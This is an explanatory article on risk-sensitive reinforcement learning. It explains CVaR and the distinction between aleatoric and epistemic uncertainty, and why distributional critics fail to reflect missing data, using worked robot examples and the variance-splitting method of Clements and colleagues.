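# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

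## Risk-averse objectives and the two kinds of uncertainty

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most algorithms maximise the average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because an agent with a high average reward can still occasionally fail disastrously. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that may work best for most patients but seriously harm a few. A doctor may reasonably prefer a milder treatment that does slightly worse on average.

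An agent can get a bad outcome because its environment is random, so the same action sometimes goes well and sometimes badly. This is aleatoric uncertainty. It can also get a bad outcome because it has too little experience to tell that an action is dangerous, which is epistemic uncertainty. Much of the trouble in this field comes from treating a measure of aleatoric uncertainty as if it also covered epistemic uncertainty.

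### Decision processes, returns and critics

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

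R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the environment is random, the return is random too: two runs of one policy from one starting state can end very differently.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by a road or by a shortcut. It has driven the road thousands of times, and the return there has ten equally likely outcomes: −6, 0, 4, 6, 8, 8, 10, 10, 10 and 10, with a mean of 6.

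Most reinforcement learning systems contain a critic, a learned function (nowadays a neural network) that estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. An ordinary critic outputs only the mean return, which is 6 for the road. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the whole return distribution, commonly in one of two forms. A categorical critic has a fixed grid of return values and learns a probability for each. A quantile critic has fixed probabilities and learns the return values that go with them, so one with ten quantiles could store the road as exactly the ten numbers above. Both kinds learn from observed rewards combined with the critic's own estimates at the next state. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) uses the categorical form for risk-sensitive work because it can represent distributions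 that are lopsided or have several peaks, which matters for estimating risk accurately.

### Conditional value at risk

With a return distribution to hand, one still needs a rule that turns it into a single number to maximise. The most common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the mean of the worst α fraction of returns. Its definition builds on the value at risk, VaR, which is simply the return at the α quantile. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define CVaR as the average of all the quantiles up to α:

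CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(R) du

For the road at α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the two returns −6 and 0, so the CVaR is −3. At α = 0.25, the integral covers the two worst outcomes and half the probability of the third, which gives (0.1 × −6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.25 = −1.6. Many papers use a simpler formula, the expected return given that the return is no higher than the VaR. *Return Capping* (2025) restricts that formula to continuous distributions. The road shows why: at α = 0.25 the formula counts the third outcome in full, averaging −6, 0 and 4 to get about −0.67, which is too high.

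The value at risk alone does not measure how low returns fall beyond the threshold. If the worst return on the road were −60 instead of −6, the 20% quantile would stay at 0, but the CVaR would fall from −3 to −30.

Papers define the CVaR level differently. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) applied CVaR to investment portfolio losses, with β as the probability level and α as the loss threshold. *Risk averse non-stationary multi-armed bandits* (2021) gives typical values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.95 means the worst 5% of losses. In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), α = 0 gives the plain mean, whereas Luo and Delage get it at α = 1. The text of *SENTINEL* describes α as the worst share, but one of its formulas has 1 − α in its place. From here on, α is the size of the worst share of returns, so α = 0.05 is the worst 5% and α = 1 gives the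 mean. A level of 0.95 in the other convention becomes 0.05.

Optimizing CVaR takes a lot of data. Luo and Delage explain that the standard policy-gradient method runs a batch of N trajectories but learns only from the αN worst, so at α = 0.05 it uses only fifty trajectories from a batch of a thousand. CVaR also does not decompose neatly over time, so applying it once to the total return and applying it afresh at every step give different results. Rigter illustrates this with a process in which two random transitions lead to four equally likely endings. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the runs have total costs of 2 and 4, so the CVaR of the total cost is 3. Applying CVaR at each step amounts to assuming the worse transition both times, which gives 4. The step-by-step version compounds the pessimism and can be far more conservative.

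### Randomness and ignorance

Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and watching more tosses will not help. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin's bias is unknown, the chance of heads is also uncertain. This second uncertainty is epistemic, and tossing the coin reduces it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in the estimated chance of heads shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. For a nearly fair coin, the typical error is about 0.16 after ten tosses and about 0.016 after a thousand.

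Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same probability distribution, so a single distribution cannot show which kind is behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili is at fifty-fifty, just as with a coin toss, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

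Hüllermeier and Waegeman report the view, common among Bayesian statisticians, that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often does not matter, because an agent that must make a single immediate decision can use the overall probabilities. The distinction is useful when the agent can decline to act, wait, or gather more information, and a driving robot can usually do at least one of these.

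The terms come from engineering and predate their use in machine learning. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatory", the engineers' spelling, to the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Earthquake specialists keep the two strictly separate, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes this separation as fundamental to the method of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. The standard reference in structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), defines the terms pragmatically. An uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

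On that account, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how the model describes the state, and it is sharp only once that description is fixed. Suppose the bad runs on the robot's road happen on icy days. To a robot without a thermometer, these runs are random, and more driving will not make them predictable. With a thermometer, the robot can learn to predict some of the variation that had seemed random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about classifiers, where an extra feature can separate two classes that overlapped before, and they concede that "reducible" is less precise than it seems.

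Engineers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by using two layers of probability, an inner one for randomness and an outer one for ignorance. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. If both are normally distributed, the structure fails with probability 0.0027. But this assumes the means and standard deviations are known. If the true mean strength were 45, the failure probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high. The inner layer gives a failure probability for each setting of the parameters, and the outer layer describes how plausible each setting is. Li and colleagues complain that engineers understand the theory but still mix the layers in practice.

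### Risk over outcomes and risk over environments

In reinforcement learning the outer layer ranges over possible environments. Return to the robot, which has taken the shortcut only twice and earned 10 both times. Suppose two environments are possible. In one the shortcut is sound and always returns 10. In the other it is unsafe: half the runs return 10, and half end in a fall with a return of −20. If both were equally plausible to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the shortcut is unsafe after two good runs:

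(0.5 × ¼) / (0.5 × ¼ + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2

An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible environments (or to the parameters of a model) after seeing the data. Exact posteriors are rarely feasible for neural networks, so practitioners often train an ensemble of separate networks and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *SENTINEL*, for instance, uses an ensemble of categorical critics that differ through bootstrap resampling, in which each critic trains on a random subset or reweighting of the same data.

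An objective can be averse to either layer. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write both in terms of expected utility. Let μ be an environment, ξ the belief over environments (here the posterior) and U a concave function, which values a loss as worse than an equal gain is good. The aleatoric objective is to choose the policy that maximises

∫ E_μ[U(R)] dξ(μ)

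and the epistemic objective is to maximise

∫ U(E_μ[R]) dξ(μ)

The aleatoric formula applies U to the return of each run, so it penalises returns that vary from run to run. In the epistemic formula, U is applied to the average return within each environment. Averaging removes the variation between runs, so U penalises only the differences between environments.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use the exponential utility U(x) = e^(βx)/β, which is risk-averse when β is negative. A risk-neutral robot prefers the shortcut, which has a mean return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, against 6 for the road. With β = −0.1, the routes can be compared by their certainty equivalents, the guaranteed returns worth as much as the gambles. Under the epistemic objective, the road is still worth 6 because the robot knows it thoroughly, while the shortcut is worth about 4.7. Under the aleatoric objective, the road is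 worth about 4.4 and the shortcut about −0.7. The robot therefore chooses the road under both objectives, though for different reasons.

The labels are slightly misleading, though, because the aleatoric objective responds to randomness alone only when the environment is known. Otherwise, averaging utilities over the belief pools all the environments into one distribution, which loses the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a bet pays 1 on heads and −1 on tails, and the coin is either known to be fair or is a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The aleatoric formula gives both bets the same value, half of U(1) plus half of U(−1), although the trick coin involves no randomness. The epistemic formula gives the fair coin U(0) and the trick coin the lower value, half of U(1) plus half of U(−1).

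The difference shows up over many runs. If another path is known from long experience to cause a fall one time in ten, the chance of a fall on the next run is 10% for both that path and the robot's shortcut. Over a hundred runs, the familiar path will cause about ten falls, while the shortcut will cause none with probability 0.8 or about fifty with probability 0.2. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned engineers about this effect, in which ignorance makes random events dependent because one unknown fact affects them all. Learning more can also make the next run harder to predict. A single fall would prove the shortcut unsafe, which would end the robot's ignorance but raise the predicted chance of another fall from 10% to 50%.

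Early work on decision processes treated aversion to randomness and aversion to ignorance separately. Howard and Matheson, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), maximised the certainty equivalent of the reward with a constant degree of risk aversion, assuming known probabilities. Satia and Lave, in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973), dropped that assumption. Judging by its title, an MIT report by Silver, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), had already proposed doing so. Satia and Lave formulated the problem in two ways, a Bayesian one with probabilities over environments and a game-theoretic one in which the agent prepares for the worst possible environment. Rigter points out that preparing for the environment with the worst expected return guards against ignorance but not against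 randomness. For the shortcut, the agent would plan on −5, however small the posterior probability that the shortcut is unsafe.

Distributional reinforcement learning falls on the same side of this divide as Howard and Matheson's work. Eriksson and colleagues observe that its methods typically model aleatoric uncertainty and do not explicitly represent what the agent has yet to learn. Yet some of the most important dangers come from the agent's ignorance. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which reviews 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, gives the example of a hole in a deterministic world, which an agent with enough experience always avoids but a new agent may walk into.

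A critic that fitted the robot's two trips over the shortcut exactly would put all its probability on a return of 10. The shortcut's CVaR would then be 10 at every level α, compared with −3 for the well-known road at α = 0.2. A robot that maximised CVaR to be careful would therefore take the shortcut. What can we conclude from the CVaR of a learned return distribution in states where the agent has little data?

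## Why a distributional critic does not register missing data

Because of its training rule, a distributional critic stores an estimate of how returns vary but not how many returns went into that estimate. On its own, it therefore provides very little information about missing data.

### One training step

A quantile critic stores m return values, θ₁ to θₘ, for each state and action. Each value θᵢ has a fixed level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), the share of returns that should fall below it. With four quantiles, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule that moves each value towards the point where that share of returns falls below it. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) studies the simplest form of this rule, in which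 the critic is a table with a separate row of numbers for each state.

The critic trains on one transition at a time, in which the agent leaves state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The agent has not yet seen the rest of the return, so the critic uses its own estimates at s′ instead. It discounts each estimate and adds the reward, which gives m bootstrapped targets, r + γθⱼ(s′). If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the four estimates at s′ are −10, 0, 10 and 10, the targets are −8, 1, 10 and 10.

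The quantile loss compares every target with every current estimate at s. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss at level τ is

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0})

where 1{u < 0} equals 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A target above the estimate costs τ per unit of distance, and a target below it costs 1 − τ. At the 12.5% level, targets below the estimate cost seven times as much as targets above it, which pushes the estimate down until only one target in eight lies below it. A gradient step on this loss gives the update

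θᵢ(s) ← θᵢ(s) + η(τᵢ − share of targets below θᵢ(s))

where η is the step size. Suppose the estimates at s are 0, 2, 4 and 6. A quarter of the targets lie below 0, and half lie below each of the other three. With η = 0.8 (large, to keep the numbers round), the estimates become −0.1, 1.9, 4.1 and 6.3.

The update depends only on which targets lie below an estimate, not on how far below. Had the lowest target been −800 instead of −8, the new estimates would be the same. Rowland and colleagues show that bounding the update in this way helps with convergence, because a single extreme reward cannot move the estimates far. For a risk-averse agent, it also means that the estimates take many updates to reflect the size of a disaster.

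Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the version by Dabney and colleagues, the network has 200 outputs for every action, the loss is slightly smoothed, and the target uses the action with the highest mean at s′. The rest of the step is the same.

### What the output leaves out

This procedure does not report how often the agent has visited s. The levels τᵢ are constants, the designer picks the step size, and the output is a list of return values. The designer can make the step size shrink with the number of visits, but the output still does not include that number.

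When a distributional critic is fitted by minimizing average loss, copying every observation a hundred times leaves that average unchanged. The best estimates therefore stay the same and don't distinguish one copy of the data from a hundred. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and that some researchers use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that an agent relying on dropout cannot distinguish one pass through the data from many.

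Judging how far to trust the quantiles therefore requires storing something besides them. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) builds confidence intervals for a tabular quantile critic. One of its methods stores a running statistic of how the estimates moved during training, and the other stores histograms of the observed rewards. The intervals narrow roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, but nothing in the quantiles themselves narrows this way.

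Cheng and Zhang also write out the update for the realistic case in which the agent visits one state at a time. The update contains a factor that is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others, so a state the agent never visits keeps its initial values.

Bootstrapping then spreads those values to other states. Suppose the delivery robot has driven to a riverbank thousands of times, earning a reward of 1 on the way, but has never crossed the ford there. If all the initial estimates for crossing are 0 and its current policy is to cross, every target for the drive to the riverbank is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. After enough drives, all the estimates for the drive equal 1, with no spread. If the initial estimates for crossing had been 50, the estimates for the drive would all equal 46, also with no spread. The critic has learned the reward along the way very precisely, but the rest of each estimate comes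 from the initial values for crossing, which no data has corrected.

A robot that learns by acting keeps making the mistake until it tries the ford, but if it learns from a fixed set of recorded data, the mistake may last indefinitely. Choosing the action with the highest estimated mean return makes the problem worse because, among untried actions, it favours those whose initial estimates are too high.

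An agent that does keep track of its ignorance can also lose it at this step. Osband and colleagues consider a state that always leads to a second state without reward, so that both have the same value. The agent's belief about the second value is a normal distribution Y with variance σ_Y². If it trains its belief X about the first value to minimise the expected squared difference, treating the two as independent, the quantity to minimise is

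(μ_X − μ_Y)² + σ_X² + σ_Y²

which is smallest when σ_X = 0. The agent becomes certain about the first state while still unsure about the second. A distributional critic avoids this particular fault, since its loss matches the whole distribution at the next state. But the spread it carries backwards is the spread of outcomes stored there, which did not measure ignorance in the first place.

### Fifty crossings without a disaster

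Now let the robot cross the ford. The crossing returns +1, except that with probability 1% the current sweeps the robot away and the return is −100. The worst 5% of returns consist of the 1% of disasters and another 4% of ordinary crossings, so the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is

(0.01 × −100 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −19.2

The chance of seeing no disaster in 50 crossings is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In that case a critic that fits the data exactly puts all its probability on +1, and its CVaR is +1. The other possibilities are:

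| Disasters in 50 crossings | Probability | CVaR at α = 0.05 from the fitted critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 30.6% | −39.4 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −79.8 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −100 |

The probability-weighted average of these estimates is about −18.9, very close to the true value of −19.2. But no single robot's estimate is near the true value. Most robots will rate the ford as perfectly safe, and the rest will rate it as at least twice as bad as it is.

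After 5,000 crossings without a disaster, the fitted critic would be identical to the one fitted after 50 and would again give +1, but this time the figure would deserve some trust. At 95% confidence, 50 clean crossings are compatible with any disaster rate up to about 5.8%, at which the CVaR would be −100. With 5,000 clean crossings, the highest compatible rate is about 0.06%, at which the CVaR would be −0.2.

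The error also carries over to estimates for earlier actions. For the drive to the riverbank followed by the crossing, the fitted critic gives a CVaR of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, whereas the true value is 1 + 0.9 × (−19.2), or about −16.3.

All this assumes that the critic fits its data exactly, but a real critic may not, for example because it has too few quantiles. Dabney and colleagues used 32 quantiles in a small grid world, and the lowest is at about the 1.6% level. Such a critic would miss a 1% disaster even with unlimited data, because the correct value for every quantile is +1. With 200 quantiles, as in their Atari experiments, the correct value for the two lowest is −100, and the mean of the lowest ten is exactly −19.2.

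The critic also learns slowly. In the tabular update with a step size of 0.1, an ordinary crossing raises the lowest of the 200 quantiles by 0.00025, and a disaster lowers it by about 0.1. On average it falls by 0.00075 per update, so it takes about 135,000 updates to fall from +1 to −100. A single disaster in the first 50 crossings would barely change it. Neural network training reuses old data and adapts step sizes, so the figure for a real system will differ, but the difficulty is general. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, find that extreme quantiles are pulled less strongly towards their targets than central ones, although they also fluctuate less.

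Many risk-averse methods nevertheless take their tail estimates from a single distributional critic. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network that takes a level τ as input and outputs the corresponding return. Sampling τ only from the bottom of the range makes the agent risk-averse, and sampling between 0 and α gives the CVaR. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same for a safety cost, but samples from the top of the range because high costs are bad. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC; Yang and colleagues, 2021) likewise limits the CVaR of a learned cost distribution. These methods can be sound where data are plentiful. At a ford with 50 clean crossings, however, as on the shortcut, a smaller α does not make the agent any more cautious. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*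 (2026) examines how far trained distributional critics can be relied on in this way.

### Two accounts of the learned spread

Some researchers say the spread of a learned return distribution represents only aleatoric uncertainty, which seems to conflict with how others describe it. Dabney and colleagues write that the distribution is "not designed to capture the uncertainty in the estimate of the value function". *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the distribution a network outputs for given parameters, and epistemic uncertainty as a posterior over the parameters. A single critic has only one setting of its parameters, so it cannot represent uncertainty about them. In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat the variance of a learned return distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty of the environment.

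The other account is that the spread mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Clements and colleagues (2019), among others, start from this premise and try to separate the two.

Both accounts are right, but they describe different stages of training. Rowland and colleagues prove that the tabular quantile critic converges with probability 1 to a fixed point determined by the environment, the policy and the number of quantiles. This fixed point doesn't depend on the starting values, and apart from approximation error it reflects only the randomness of the returns. But the proof assumes that training runs forever and updates every state at every step. The finite-time bounds of Cheng and colleagues also assume a simulator that supplies a fresh transition for every state at each iteration. Their error falls roughly as √(m/T), where T is the number of updates for each state. These assumptions exclude states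 with missing data.

Before convergence, the spread of the critic's distribution reflects the progress of training as well as the environment. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of (Categorical) Distributional Loss*, describe how the current estimate can lag behind the randomness in its targets, so that training sometimes has to widen the distribution and sometimes has to narrow it.

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, work out the effect of small samples exactly for a simple case. An agent goes left or right and then picks one of several actions, whose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It tries each action N times and then passes the results back to the starting state. The variance of the learned distribution there depends on which rewards the agent happened to draw, so it is itself random. Döring and colleagues show that it has

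mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/(N − 1)

The mean of the learned variance does not depend on N, the number of tries, so it is the same after five tries as after five thousand. A measure of ignorance would have to start high and fall. The error in the learned variance does fall with N. Its typical size is √(2/(N − 1)) times the true variance, or about 71% after five tries, 20% after 51 and 2% after 5,001. Döring and colleagues therefore call the learned variance an unbiased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, disturbed by epistemic uncertainty that shrinks with N. The error can make the spread look too narrow or too wide, and too narrow is slightly more likely when the sample is small.

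Algorithms that pick the action with the highest estimate tend to overestimate its value, and *ADDQ* corrects for this more strongly where the learned variance is relatively large. In the same example, Döring and colleagues prove that the overestimation is at least proportional to σ/√N, so it depends on the number of tries as well as on the noise. The variance can help to identify noisy actions, but it does not systematically indicate which actions the agent has rarely tried.

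The errors are more lopsided when disasters are rare. The true variance of the ford's return is about 101, but after 50 crossings a fitted critic's estimate of it is 0 with probability 60.5%, and about 200 or more otherwise.

Initial values can make a critic appear to register missing data. Suppose a tabular categorical critic for the ford starts with its probability spread evenly from −100 to +1, and each update replaces 5% of the old distribution with the new target. After 50 clean crossings, 7.7% of the initial distribution remains. The worst 5% of returns lie entirely within that remnant, so the CVaR is about −67, which looks like suitable caution about a ford with little data.

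The caution, however, depends on the number of updates, not the number of crossings. Most modern systems store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the robot replays its 50 crossings until it has made 200 updates, the remnant shrinks to less than 0.01% and the CVaR rises to nearly +1, although the robot has learned nothing new about the river. If the critic had started with all its probability on a single value, it would not have been cautious even at the start. In a neural network, training on one state also changes the outputs for others. Osband and colleagues note that their own networks' predictions where there is little or no data depend on how the network generalises. A rarely visited state may inherit the narrow distribution of a familiar one that looks similar.

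The spread of the critic's return distribution slightly reflects epistemic uncertainty early in training, but it can be too wide or too narrow for reasons that have little to do with how much the agent knows.

### Mistaking randomness for ignorance

A wide return distribution is not a sign that the agent has more to learn. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. More tosses narrow the posterior over the probability of heads, but the learned distribution of outcomes settles on two spikes, at 0 and 1, and stays wide.

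They then show what the confusion costs an agent that explores by Thompson sampling. In this method, the agent draws one plausible mean reward for each action from its posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. It tries uncertain actions often and stops once it knows better. Suppose one action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, another always pays 1 − ε, where ε is less than a half, and the agent already knows both facts. Correct Thompson sampling always takes the sure payment, since there is no doubt about either mean. If the agent draws from the return distributions instead, the gamble comes up 1 half the time and beats 1 − ε. The agent then takes the gamble, at an average loss of ½ − ε. Over T steps it loses

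½(½ − ε)T

on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 200 over a thousand steps, and the loss keeps growing at the same rate however long the agent continues.

Osband and colleagues add that the reverse substitution, using a posterior over means in place of the distribution of returns, can be just as harmful, particularly when the agent is sensitive to risk. An agent that knows the ford's mean return of −0.01 precisely still needs to know that the return is occasionally −100.

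Antonov and Dayan (2024) tested this confusion experimentally in *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents explore using the value of perfect information, which is the gain an agent expects from learning an action's true mean return. This information has value only if it would change the agent's choice, either because the apparently best action turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the apparent best. Each agent takes the action with the highest sum of estimated mean and value of information.

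An agent can overvalue information when it treats a return distribution as a belief about the mean, as the robot's road shows. The robot knows the road thoroughly, including its mean return of 6, so further information about the road has no value. Suppose another route always returns 7. If the robot treats the road's ten equally likely returns as ten possible values of the mean, six of them exceed 7 (two are 8 and four are 10), for an average gain of 1.4 across all ten. The road then scores 6 + 1.4 = 7.4, so the robot keeps choosing it over the better route to learn a mean it already knows.

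In the experiment, two loops start and end at the same state. The right loop ends in a reward drawn from a normal distribution, and the left loop in one drawn from a mixture of two. In every state of the left loop, one of the two actions returns the agent to the start without a reward, so an agent that explores too little may never learn what the loop is worth. Antonov and Dayan compared ordinary categorical and quantile critics with two Bayesian agents, which keep explicit beliefs about the return distributions. One was Bayesian Q-learning, a method from 1998 that assumes normally distributed returns, and the other was their own Bayesian version of the categorical critic. Each agent ran for 4,000 trials in each of 40 randomly generated environments.

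When all the agents learned from the same stream of experience, the value of information fell almost to zero for the Bayesian agents. For the ordinary critics it kept fluctuating at fairly high levels, because the rewards remained random. According to Antonov and Dayan, this error is why the ordinary agents tended to keep exploring after they had found the best path.

The ordinary categorical agent took the best path in 93% of trials, against 84% for the Bayesian categorical agent, 80% for the quantile agent and 74% for Bayesian Q-learning. The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary critics miscalculate the value of information, but it does not show that this hurt their performance. Antonov and Dayan suspect that the environment was too easy to separate the two categorical agents. Bayesian Q-learning tracked epistemic uncertainty, but this did not make up for its approximation of the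 return distribution, which was the poorest of the four because it assumed normal returns and could not represent the two-peaked reward.

Their Bayesian categorical critic stores as many numbers as an ordinary one, but they are positive weights instead of probabilities, one for each return value on its grid. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. The total grows with experience, and a transition that ends an episode adds exactly 1. If such a critic for the ford started with a weight of 1 on each of the two outcomes, 50 clean crossings would give weights of 51 and 1, and 5,000 would give 5,001 and 1. The estimated chance of disaster would be 1.9% after 50 crossings and 0.02% after 5,000. An ordinary critic fitted to the same crossings would estimate zero in both cases.

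## Splitting the learned spread into randomness and ignorance

Weights that grow with each visit to a state work in a table, but a neural network has no separate row for each state, so researchers usually train several distributional critics and compare them. A wide return distribution that the critics agree on is probably due to randomness, while disagreement between them is probably due to a lack of data. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) turns this comparison into a formula that splits one variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

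### The variance decomposition

Clements and colleagues treat training a quantile critic as Bayesian inference. Up to a scale and a constant, the quantile loss is the negative logarithm of a probability density called the asymmetric Laplace, so minimising the loss finds the network parameters θ that make the observed returns most probable under that density. Adding a prior over θ gives a posterior, and each draw from the posterior is a complete critic with its own quantiles y₁(θ) to y_N(θ). Real returns may not follow the asymmetric Laplace. The designer also chooses its scale, which affects how quickly the posterior narrows as data arrive.

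Now draw a critic θ from the posterior and pick one of its quantiles i at random. Let mᵢ be the average of quantile i over all critics, and m the average of everything. Then

yᵢ(θ) − m = (yᵢ(θ) − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because for every i the differences yᵢ(θ) − mᵢ cancel out over θ. That leaves

total variance = meanᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ(θ))] + Varᵢ(mᵢ)

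The epistemic part, meanᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ(θ))], is the variance of each quantile across the critics, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part, Varᵢ(mᵢ), is the variance across quantiles of mᵢ, the average of quantile i over the critics. With unlimited data, the posterior shrinks to a single critic and the epistemic part vanishes. The aleatoric part vanishes when there is no data and the prior is centred on zero, because all the mᵢ are then equal.

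Suppose the robot has driven a forest track only a few times, and its posterior consists of two critics, A and B, each with probability ½ and each with three quantiles:

| | 25% quantile | 50% quantile | 75% quantile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | −8 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 54 |
| Critic B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | −4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 24 |

The variance across the critics is 16 for the lowest quantile, 1 for the middle one and 4 for the highest. The epistemic part is the average of these, 7. The aleatoric part is 24, the variance of the three quantiles after each is averaged across the critics. The two parts add up to 31, the variance of all six numbers pooled.

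A robot with only one of these critics would estimate the variance at 54 or 6. These estimates average 30, which is 6 more than the aleatoric term of 24. The excess comes from differences between the critics that remain after subtracting each critic's own mean. The variances between them at the three quantiles are then 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single critic's quantiles overestimates their aleatoric term on average whenever the shape of the distribution is uncertain under the posterior.

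### Estimating both parts from two networks

Averaging over the whole posterior would take many networks. Clements and colleagues use two independent draws, θ_A and θ_B, and estimate

epistemic variance ≈ ½ meanᵢ[(yᵢ(θ_A) − yᵢ(θ_B))²]

aleatoric variance ≈ Covᵢ(yᵢ(θ_A), yᵢ(θ_B))

The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice the variance. The covariance captures only the variation that the networks share, because their errors are independent and cancel on average.

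The forest track shows that both estimates are unbiased. Two independent draws from the posterior can be the same critic twice or one of each:

| Draws | Probability | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | ¼ | 0 | 54 |
| B twice | ¼ | 0 | 6 |
| One of each | ½ | 14 | 18 |
| Average | | 7 | 24 |

The estimates are exactly right on average, but an estimate from a single pair of draws is noisy. Clements and colleagues prove that this noise shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, provided that a network's outputs are uncorrelated. In practice, a network may overestimate all its quantiles together. If both networks do so, their outputs will agree and the epistemic estimate will be too low. In a small regression test, a network with 10 neurons per layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates, while one with 100 neurons per layer gave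 estimates close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks.

Bootstrapping further limits the epistemic estimate. Both networks train on the same bootstrapped targets, so their disagreement reflects how well they have learned the targets, not whether the targets are right. Clements and colleagues call this "one-step" uncertainty and consider it good enough to find rarely visited actions. But after thousands of drives to the riverbank, the two networks would give the drive similar values even if the robot had never crossed the ford.

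### The cliff experiment

Clements and colleagues used the two estimates in an agent called the uncertainty-aware deep Q-network (UA-DQN). A separate network estimates the mean return of each action, and the agent lowers this mean by λ times the aleatoric standard deviation. For each action, it then draws a score from a normal distribution centred on the lowered mean, with a variance proportional to the epistemic estimate, and takes the action with the highest score. This is Thompson sampling with a penalty for noise, so the agent avoids aleatoric uncertainty while exploring actions with high epistemic uncertainty.

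The test environment is a two-by-five grid beside a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 10. On the ledge, wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%, which ends the attempt. The ledge path returns 4.8 on average, and the safe path always returns 4. An agent with accurate estimates and λ = 0.5 should therefore choose the safe path if the standard deviation of the ledge path's return exceeds 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

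Four agents each trained with 30 random seeds. An ordinary quantile agent fell most often, because it learned to take the ledge and also explored by taking random actions. UA-DQN with λ = 0 fell only because it took the ledge. Two versions of UA-DQN with λ = 0.5 both learned the safe path. The version that measured randomness by the covariance fell least of all. The version that used the variance of a single network's quantiles took longer to find the safe path and fell more often. A likely reason is that single-network variance is too large where the networks are still unsure, so an unfamiliar safe path can look noisy.

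The difference between the two cautious agents is direct evidence for the covariance estimate, but it comes from a world of ten squares. The wind also blows often enough for an agent to experience it many times in training, unlike the 1% disaster at the ford. On five simplified Atari games, a version with no penalty for randomness outperformed three standard agents, which supports using the epistemic estimate to guide exploration.

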